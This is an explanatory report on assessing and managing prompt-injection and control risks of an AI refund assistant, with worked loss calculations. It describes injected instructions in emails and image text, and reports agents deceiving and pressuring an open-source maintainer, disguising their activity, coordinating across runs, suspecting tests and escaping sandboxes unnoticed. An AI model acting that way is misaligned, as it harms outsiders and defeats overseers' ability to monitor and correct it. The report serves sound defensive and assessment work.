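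The argument applies to current language models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. It does not mean that every system built on one is indefensible, since David C himself recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do.

NIST's discussion draft differs on one point. It recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This is reasonable for a predictive system that reads sensor data, where a command would stand out. It would be poor advice for the retailer, because the sentence "the warehouse has received the jacket" appears in both honest and fraudulent emails.

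### The case for filters and training

Filters and training reduce how often the model goes wrong, whatever the consequence. A model that resists injected instructions is less likely to issue an improper refund or to tell one customer where another lives, whereas a limit on refunds does nothing to prevent the disclosure. Filters also work at any hour and do not make honest customers wait for a person. A lower success rate also discourages fraudsters from trying again, which is why the repairs in the earlier loss estimates were worth so much.

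The repairs to the STRIDE-AI chatbot support this case, but only for attacks the testers already knew. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also advises buyers to distrust any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

Filters have drawbacks too. Suppose one flags 2% of honest emails and the retailer receives two malicious emails a month. Staff would have to read about 200 honest emails a month to find at most two malicious ones. After a few weeks, they might release flagged emails without reading them properly. A filter that is itself a language model also adds a weakness, because an attacker can address instructions to it as well.

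Training has a different drawback for the retailer, which depends on the developer to do it. A newly trained version may resist old attacks better but handle some honest complaints worse, so the retailer would have to test it on both.

### The case for limiting what the assistant may do

Limiting what a model is allowed to do works even when the model follows a fraudster's instructions. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Customers cannot issue refunds to themselves, so an assistant that has just read a customer's email should be able to request a refund but not issue one.

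The strictest version requires a person to approve every refund prompted by an email. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,500 refunds a month, and each takes two minutes to check. At 30 euros an hour, approval would cost 18,000 euros a year, and customers would wait longer for their money.

How well approval works also depends on the reviewer's attention. With 24 malicious emails a year and a success rate of 15%, the reviewer would see three or four fraudulent requests among 18,000, or about one in 5,000. Someone who has approved thousands of honest requests in a row may well approve the next without checking. The approval screen should show the order and the record of returned goods, because a reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary may be reading the fraudster's story in the assistant's words.

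Ordinary code can enforce a cheaper limit, such as allowing three automatic refunds per customer a month and sending any further requests to a person. The table compares the choices using the earlier loss estimates, in which one successful sender in 20 repeats the attack 1,000 times. Every row includes filtering and labelling, with an attack success rate of 15%. The second row assumes that reviewers miss one fraudulent request in ten.

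| Additional control | Expected loss per year | Loss if one sender repeats the attack 1,000 times in a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,120 euros | 30,000 euros on average, 200,000 if the email always works |
| Approval of every refund | About 130 euros | 3,000 euros on average, 20,000 if the email always works |
| Three refunds per customer a month | At most about 2,000 euros | 600 euros |

Approval would save about 6,000 euros a year on average, a third of what it costs. The limit of three saves less on average but protects better against a persistent sender, and it costs little to run. A fraudster can get around it by opening more accounts, although each needs an order and a means of payment. The retailer might reasonably use the limit for most refunds and keep approval for doubtful cases, such as those where the warehouse has no record of a return.

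The case for approval would be stronger if the assistant could pay 20,000 euros at a time. Microsoft argues against setting priorities by multiplying impact by likelihood, because a rare failure can still happen often in a system with millions of users. It recommends using impact to decide which risks need attention, and likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may justify human review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

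None of these limits protects customers' addresses, because the assistant's replies go out without approval. The retailer needs a program that checks each reply before it goes out and withholds any address that is not on the sender's order.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who accepts a risk should be able to bear the loss and have the power to stop the system. At the retailer, the head of finance is responsible for refunds, so is the natural person to accept the risk of fraud. The team that built the assistant should supply evidence but not accept the risk itself, because it has an interest in a favourable decision.

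Before testing, the head of finance might set a tolerance of 3,000 euros a year in expected losses and 5,000 euros in any one month. Filtering and labelling alone meet neither figure. The limit of three refunds per customer meets the annual figure, and also meets the monthly one unless someone uses nine or more accounts at once. The head of finance can accept that possibility, ask for a further control, or refuse.

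Rejecting a proposed use of AI has to be a real option when the remaining risk is too high. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature that they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. The retailer could keep an assistant that drafts replies but remove its ability to make payments.

The risk to customers' privacy needs a separate decision. The head of customer support can formally accept it, but customers would suffer most of the harm and have not agreed to any level of risk. The retailer should apply a stricter standard to this risk than to the risk of its own losses, and the law may also require it to.

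Once someone has signed to accept the remaining risk, the company should record it in its risk register, which lists known risks and their owners. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends using technology risk registers to help build the risk profile of the whole enterprise. Senior managers could then compare refund fraud through the assistant with card fraud and theft from the warehouse.

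### How a bank supervisor sorts the risks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework in November 2026 to help its examiners review how banks use AI. It includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A use's tier may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the system act on its own, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

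By the OCC's criteria, the retailer should rank its assistant above a more capable model that writes its advertisements. Many organisations would probably do the reverse, because an advanced model attracts more attention than a small program with a payment credential.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is and how wide the system's permissions are. Applied to the assistant, they separate tasks that a single rating would combine:

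- Looking up an order changes nothing and needs little oversight.
- A refund is hard to recover from a fraudster, but its size is limited.
- Nobody can recall a reply that contains a stranger's address, so replies deserve at least as much care as refunds, even though no money moves.

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A "human in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. The second is cheaper, but it would help the retailer only if someone could stop the payments before a fraudster had collected many of them.

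The OCC ties stronger controls to greater consequences, and the law firm's summary mentions accountable executives and approval at important stages of a system's life. But the framework sets no numerical tolerance, so a bank still has to decide how much loss it will accept. The framework is also not binding, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to assess themselves with it.

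AI developers publish criteria of another kind, such as the security levels that Google DeepMind recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. Because the company states them in advance, outsiders can compare them with what it later does. However, the company makes an exception for security that matches other developers', so the risk it tolerates depends partly on its competitors. The exception has some logic, because protecting one model achieves less if thieves can easily steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to the retailer, whose fraud losses would be just as large if every other shop's assistant were also vulnerable.

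### How a sign-off goes wrong

An organisation can count its controls without testing them. The retailer could report that it has all six of SAFE-AI's controls for indirect prompt injection even if they were documented but never put in place. SAFE-AI's interview answers are templates with blanks for the details, so an assessor could fill them in without trying to obtain a refund. Kressel and colleagues do expect a fuller assessment, which includes repairing controls and reassessing the repaired ones.

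Even human approval needs to be tested. The assessor should send the payment service an unapproved request and confirm that it refuses to pay. To test the reviewers, the retailer can hide false requests among the real ones. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 30, their true miss rate is probably below about 10%, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials of the assistant.

A sign-off also loses its value if managers set the tolerance after seeing the result. Suppose attacks succeed in 15% of tests, and a manager who wants to launch before Christmas then declares anything below 20% acceptable. The same manager might have set the limit at 30% if the result had been 25%. Organisations sometimes have good reasons to change a tolerance, for instance when a control turns out to cost far more than the loss it prevents. They should then keep the original figure on record and have someone other than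 the project's manager approve the new one.

The retailer may also drop a risk from its list by assigning it to a supplier who never accepted it. An entry such as "prompt injection: responsibility of the model's developer" transfers the risk only if the developer has agreed to take it. Kressel and colleagues treat most controls on an outside AI service as shared, and want the customer and the provider to determine exactly which parts each is responsible for. The developer might agree to train its models against injected instructions and to announce new versions, while the retailer remains responsible for permissions and refund limits. If the contract doesn't mention losses from injected instructions, the retailer should assume that it will bear them and count them against its own tolerance. Even if the developer agreed to pay for such losses, payment would not undo the leak of a private address.

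## Repeating the assessment after changes and incidents

When the head of finance accepts the risk of refund fraud, the acceptance covers a particular model version, system prompt and set of tools. If any of these changes, the retailer is running a system that nobody has assessed. The risk can also grow while the system stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. SP 800-30 includes a maintenance step for this reason, but largely leaves the organisation to decide which events should prompt a reassessment and which step to restart from.

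### What should reopen the assessment

A sensible rule is to return to the earliest stage whose results are no longer correct after the event, and then update the later stages to match. A new tool makes the asset list incomplete, so the retailer has to go back to the scope. A new attack technique does not change the asset list but may add a route to the threat model. Entries the event does not affect can stay as they are.

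| Event | Earliest stage to repeat | Work for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Testing, or scope if the version accepts new kinds of input | Rerun the old attacks, write new ones and check ordinary complaints |
| Changed system prompt or refund policy | Testing | The same, on a smaller scale |
| New tool or wider permission | Scope | Add the power to the asset list and work out the most it could cost |
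| New data source | Scope | Find out who can write to it and add it to the diagram |
| New attack technique | Threats | Look for a route to the assistant and test any that exists |
| Patch to ordinary software | Testing | Repeat the ordinary checks only |
| Large change in the number of orders | Scoring | Recalculate the losses |
| Incident or near-miss | Depends on the cause | Find the cause and correct the stage that missed it |
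| Twelve months with none of these | Scope | Check that the diagram still matches the system |

If a fraudster used an input missing from the diagram, the scope was wrong. If the testers had tried the same route without success, their attacks were not varied enough. If an attack worked in the expected way but more often than expected, the scores need to be revised. If a limit let through a payment it should have stopped, the system needs a new control.

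Some alarming discoveries require little reassessment. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that adapted its strategy from one device to the next. The retailer would find no route from this worm to the assistant's prompt. The worm might reach the mail server, but ordinary server security covers that risk.

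A trigger for reassessment works only if someone notices the event. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. An employee could connect one without thinking of it as a security decision. The payment service should therefore reject any tool that lacks an approved credential, so that the employee has to ask for one. The retailer can also log the model version with every reply and send an alert when the version changes.

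### Patches, audits and the pace of releases

Security teams usually handle changes to ordinary software through patch cycles and periodic audits. Many vendors release patches on a fixed schedule, often monthly, and describe what each one changes. Users install the patch and check that the main functions still work, without repeating the rest of the assessment. An audit examines the whole system, perhaps once a year.

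A new model version may be delivered like a software patch, but its developer cannot list every response that has changed. Test results from the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if the retailer's own code is identical.

By the autumn of 2026, a leading developer could release several new models within two months. Even if the retailer's developer replaced its model only once every two months, an annual audit would be out of date within two months. Testing each version would keep the results current, but if each round took two testers three days, the retailer would need 36 person-days of testing a year.

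The retailer can save some of this time by rerunning its recorded attacks automatically and reserving its testers for new ones. If the developer allows it, the retailer can also stay on its current version while it tests the next. This gives it a few weeks, but it goes without any improvements in the new version during that time, and the developer will eventually withdraw the old one.

### A proof about guardrails

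Even if the retailer could freeze its assistant, it would have to keep testing. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. An adversarial prompt is text written to push an AI system into forbidden behaviour.

The argument adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as a new rule creates a larger set with unprovable truths of its own. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

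In a preprint with the same title, Vassilev (2025) starts from these definitions:

- A policy Π determines which prompts are unacceptable.
- Γ is the set of prompts that Π deems unacceptable and blocks.
- A checker C examines a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) = 1 if and only if T is true and C can verify p as a proof of it.

Guardrails of every kind, from filters to trained refusals, count as checkers. The proof then runs as follows:

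1. Γ is infinite. Anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it, so there is no longest one.
2. Take a whole number n. For a prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Because Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts in it.
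4. Now write a program that searches through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
5. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. A million, for example, takes only 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
6. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never verifies T for any prompt, although T is true for infinitely many.

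The contradiction resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number not describable in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in only ten words.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the argument to real models, which have a finite context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

### How far the proof reaches

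The formal result is narrower than this conclusion. The truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without that information. Γ also contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so the theorem gives no example of a harmful prompt that gets through. A filter that rejected every email would stop every attack by email but would be useless. The retailer needs to know whether a filter can stop all malicious emails and still let honest ones through, which the theorem does not cover.

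The version for finite context windows is weaker still. The search program has to contain the checker, so n must be larger than the size of the checker's code. But a program that prints a prompt is only slightly longer than the prompt. If the checker takes up gigabytes and the longest possible prompt a few megabytes, T is false for every prompt once n is large enough for the argument to work. Vassilev counts such cases as satisfying the theorem because no checker can verify a false statement, but failing to verify a false statement is not a weakness in a checker.

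Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails have to interpret ambiguous language. A request to "show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" might come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can hide their intentions in role-play, poetry, extreme politeness or a conversation that escalates gradually, and no finite list of rules will cover every method. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. David C's argument that language models cannot separate instructions from data leads to much the same practical conclusion. The retailer therefore has good reason to expect that a working email exists, even though the theorem does not establish it.

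The conclusion would hold whether one malicious email in ten worked or one in a trillion, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, which means defenders can still try to make them harder to find.

The proof also does not show that limits on an agent's powers fail, although the claim about "no finite set of guardrails" may seem to cover them because Vassilev lists role-based access control and approval workflows as guardrails. The theorem is about what a checker can verify about prompts, and the retailer's 200-euro limit does not depend on any judgement about the prompt. The code enforcing the limit could contain a bug, and a fraudster could deceive a human approver, but neither problem has anything to do with Gödel's theorem.

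### Continuous testing and its cost

According to NIST's account of the proof, Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, that developers and operators update their guardrails against the prompts found, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

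The retailer's limit of three refunds per customer a month means one account can collect at most 600 euros a month, so a fraudster who needs weeks to find a working email may not bother. But the same email may work on other shops that use the same model. If it worked on 100 shops with the same limit, it could bring in 60,000 euros a month. The limit contains the retailer's own losses but may not make the attack unprofitable, which is one reason to report new attacks to the model's developer.

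Constant red teaming is realistic for a developer, but a retailer with two part-time testers will have to rely on published attacks, automatic reruns and occasional fresh attempts. Each guardrail update also needs at least a small retest, in case the new rule blocks honest complaints. For a small organisation, preparing to limit the damage from attacks is probably most valuable, since it helps even against those nobody has found yet.

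### A line or a loop

NIST presents the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. Critics of staged assessment similarly object that a sequence that runs from scoping to sign-off assumes a finished system. Framework authors can reply that their steps form a loop, or that users can take them in any order.

Most of the frameworks treat risk assessment as a continuing process. Neither SP 800-30 nor the AI RMF imposes a strict order, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies throughout a high-risk system's life. NIST's announcement of version 2.0 of the AI RMF showed the framework's four functions in a circle. The main exception is STRIDE-AI, whose phases end with a report.

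Assessment can be more linear in practice than in the texts. The STRIDE-AI tool locks its phases so that users complete them in order. A contract for an outside assessment may end when the assessor delivers the report, and an audit certificate keeps its date even if the system changes the following week. Managers who have paid for the report and signed it have little reason to ask for another round. A circular diagram does not specify who starts the next round, when it starts, or how it is funded.

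There is little evidence about what organisations do in practice. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that not many organisations have updated their incident response plans for AI. IQT (2026), which offers a guidebook on the subject, also says that few are prepared for AI failures. Neither source gives a figure or direct evidence about repeated assessments.

A software tool could make assessors return to earlier stages as easily as it could make them follow the stages in order. For example, if a tester recorded an input that was missing from the asset list, the tool could lock the final report until someone had corrected the scope. The retailer could achieve much the same result with a written list of events that trigger a reassessment and a named person responsible for each.

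### Ten practices for handling incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides incident management into five stages with ten voluntary practices. The agencies want organisations to consult the practices continuously, not just after an incident. The table adds what each stage could mean for the retailer.

| Stage | Practices | Use for the assistant |
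|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Narrow credentials, a switch that stops refunds, and a drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Alerts on unusual refunds, and planted refunds to test the alerts |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the email, the full prompt and the model version; stop refunds |
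| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the attack on the repaired system before restoring refunds |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell the developer and any customers whose data leaked, and the authorities where the law requires it |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA say that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, and NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation using SI to adopt them. The practices concern control incidents, in which nobody instructed the agent to do what it did, so they don't cover a refund caused by a fraudster's email. The retailer can also use the five stages for fraud, since it would need evidence and a way to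 stop payments in either case.

Much of the detailed advice on preparation assumes a more capable agent than the retailer's. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, to route any network access through a monitored gateway, and to restrict channels through which an agent could copy model weights. They recommend using AI systems as red-team testers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The advice on staff readiness, which is to score the severity of incidents, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems, suits organisations of any size.

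*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agents' actions, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. But none of the ten practices is named for revising the risk assessment, so an organisation might strengthen its containment, resume operation and leave an old likelihood estimate in its risk register. In ordinary cyber-security, NIST (2025) had already made incident response part of risk management and given all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework a role in incident response.

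An up-to-date assessment also speeds up the response to an incident. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue the accounts and keys that their AI systems use, map the data flows, document how the system fails, and prepare a decision tree for containment. The retailer already has most of this from its asset list, diagram and tests. For the decision tree, it needs to know what it can switch off and what that would cost. Having staff approve every refund would cost about 50 euros a day at the earlier estimate of 1,500 refunds a month, so the retailer can stop automatic refunds on a fairly weak suspicion.

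### The gaps NIST found

The October practices followed a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 that had more than 400 participants. In their presentation there, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. They asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and planned separate work on each kind.

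NIST later published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the areas that need more work include:

- NIST's cyber-security guidelines on incident response, which need updating
- resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users

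The division of responsibilities matters most to the retailer. After a fraud, it would have the email, the order and the payment record, while the developer would know what had changed in the model, so neither could fully explain the incident alone. The retailer's contract should state which records the developer keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will answer questions. Without such a clause, the retailer might know that refunds rose after an update but never learn why.

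### Revising the likelihood

The retailer originally expected 24 malicious emails a year and a success rate of 15%, or 3.6 successful senders a year. Suppose that in the first six months it confirms that six different senders have obtained unearned refunds. Doubling the six to get a yearly rate of 12 would ignore the earlier estimate, while keeping 3.6 would ignore the incidents. A weighted estimate uses both:

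revised rate = (r × w + k) / (w + d × t)

Here r is the earlier yearly estimate, and its weight, w, is the number of years of complete records the retailer thinks it is worth. The retailer has found k successes in t years, and its checks find a share d of all successes. The formula is exact if successes occur independently at a steady rate and the earlier belief follows a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate.

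If the retailer gives its earlier estimate the weight of half a year and assumes that it has found every fraud, the revised rate is (3.6 × 0.5 + 6) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 7.8 successful senders a year. If it plants 20 unearned refunds and its weekly review finds only ten, d is about 0.5 and the rate rises to 7.8 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 10.4.

The adjustment can be important because organisations do miss incidents. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Organisations also discover some incidents late. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected only in late September. If the retailer usually takes two months to discover a fraud, its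 records for the latest two months will be nearly empty, and it should leave those months out.

The retailer should record how far each attack got, including near-misses. Hoefer argues that an accident reveals one failure, while near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. If an email persuades the model to request a fourth refund and the limit blocks it, the retailer loses nothing but learns that the email works on the model.

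A failed email leaves fewer traces in those records than a successful one, so the retailer will probably undercount attempts and overestimate the success rate. The formula updates the number of successful senders directly, so the retailer doesn't have to estimate attempts and the success rate separately.

### Reassessing the assistant

At 10.4 successful senders a year, the risk is well above what the head of finance accepted. A first success costs 200 euros, and one sender in 20 comes back for up to 600 euros a month, or 7,200 a year, so the average is 200 + 7,200/20 = 560 euros per successful sender. The expected loss has risen from about 2,000 to about 5,800 euros a year, which exceeds the tolerance of 3,000. The finance team stops automatic refunds the same afternoon.

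Staff examine the six cases and find that four of the emails included a photograph of a damaged item with small text instructing the assistant to pay. In July the developer had replaced the model with a version that reads text in images. The application team had then rerun its 50 old emails three times each, and the attack succeeded in 12 of the 150 trials, or 8%. This looked like an improvement on 15%, so nobody reconsidered the scope of the assessment.

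The retailer now goes back to the scope and adds attached images to the list of the assistant's inputs. In the threat model, it adds images to the attack tree as a third way for the fraudster's text to reach the assistant, alongside the email and the warehouse note. The testers write 20 emails with instructions hidden in photographs and send each three times. The attack succeeds in 27 of the 60 trials, or 45%.

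Two controls would address this. Staff could approve every refund that involves a photograph, which would cost 3,600 euros a year if there were 300 such refunds a month, or the program that assembles the prompt could leave images out. The retailer chooses the second control because the assistant handled complaints without photographs until July. An engineer checks the code and confirms with test emails that no image reaches the model.

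Only two of the six fraudsters had used text alone. With the same weights as before, the estimate for the remaining route is (1.8 + 2) / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 5.1 successful senders a year, and the expected loss is about 2,800 euros. This is just within the tolerance, but fraudsters who can no longer use photographs may go back to text. One more confirmed fraud by text in the next three months would raise the expected loss to nearly 3,100 euros. The head of finance restores automatic refunds, accepts the risk for three months and adds a further fraud by text in that time to the list of triggers for reopening the decision.

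## When the AI system is itself the threat

In the attacks considered so far, somebody used the assistant to get the retailer's money or data. An agent can also exceed its limits when nobody has attacked it, and the assistant then appears three times in the assessment. It is an asset because the retailer depends on it and has given it credentials. Its tendency to act on the wrong text is a vulnerability, and it is also a threat if it does things nobody asked for.

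The ordinary risk assessment procedure works badly when the AI system is itself the threat. SP 800-30 has assessors rate an attacker's capability, intent and targeting. They can judge a thief's intent to some extent because thieves want money, but they have no comparable way to rate what an agent will do unprompted. Controls are also harder to place, since a written instruction restrains an assistant only if the assistant follows it. Jackson and colleagues note that the designers of STRIDE, FAIR and CVSS had human attackers in mind, so these methods do not account for an AI system that is itself a threat.

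### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

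"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes prompt injection and deliberately planted backdoors. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate from the AI system, from cyber-security incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent can also cause a control incident without breaching any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

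The definition depends on the cause, so the retailer can apply it only if it has kept the whole prompt. A 200-euro payment that the assistant makes against policy is fraud if the email contained a request for it, and possibly a control incident if nothing in the input did.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a well-documented case in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cyber-security challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

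In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

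The maintainer refused the submission, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI believes they did so to complete the task. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access acceptable for those earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

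Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual, as AISI stresses, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### How far insider-threat practice helps

Security teams already have methods for dealing with people who misuse valid credentials. An employer checks references, limits access to what each job requires, splits sensitive tasks between two people, looks for unusual activity and withdraws access when someone leaves.

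Much of this also applies to agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege for them, and add measures that few employers could impose on staff, such as single-use computing infrastructure and limits on which other agents an agent can communicate with. In AISI's case the agents communicated through a public website, so these limits have to cover the internet as well as the internal network.

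Deterrence works less well on AI agents than on employees, most of whom fear dismissal or prosecution. Colleagues may also notice that an employee has debts or a grievance, but an agent pursuing its assigned task gives no such warning signs. Splitting a task between two copies of a model is also less effective than splitting it between two employees, who are unlikely to make the same bad decision for the same reason. The copies have the same weights, so a case that misleads one will often mislead the other. The retailer should therefore get any second opinion on refunds from a person, ordinary code or at least a different model.

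Agents have an advantage over employees in that an organisation can put the same model through thousands of trials before giving it any access. The usefulness of these trials depends on whether the model behaves at work as it did in the tests.

### When a model suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many of the results were misleading.

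Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being evaluated is connected to its choices, which is closer to what an assessor needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during its behavioural audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, in either direction.

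The effect on an assessment could be large. The retailer's 150 clean trials put the success rate of similar attacks below about 2%, if the trials were independent. Suppose that the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, that it did so in 96% of the trials, and that it never suspects a test with real customers. Only six trials are then informative, and the upper limit becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

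If suspicion affected 43% of the trials, about 86 would remain and the limit would be about 3.4%. Both percentages come from other tests, so neither gives the right correction for the retailer. The calculation only shows how much the limit depends on the share of trials affected by suspicion, which is unknown.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the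 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and missed one from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

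Monitoring agents as they work could make up for unreliable tests, but this is becoming harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's page, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required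 the most complicated actions.

### Anthropic's own risk ratings

In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, as "low". It had earlier used "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fuller argument for such ratings. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It considered severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and expected its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. The limitations it listed included that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believed.

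AISI's December results are relevant to both of those limitations. They also measure a different part of the risk from Anthropic's own controlled tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in those tests. Anthropic measured how readily the model oversteps, while AISI's 45% is how often it succeeds when it tries. An SP 800-30 assessment includes both estimates. A lower tendency to escape offsets a higher success rate only if the drop is large enough, and the tendency may look low because the model suspected a test.

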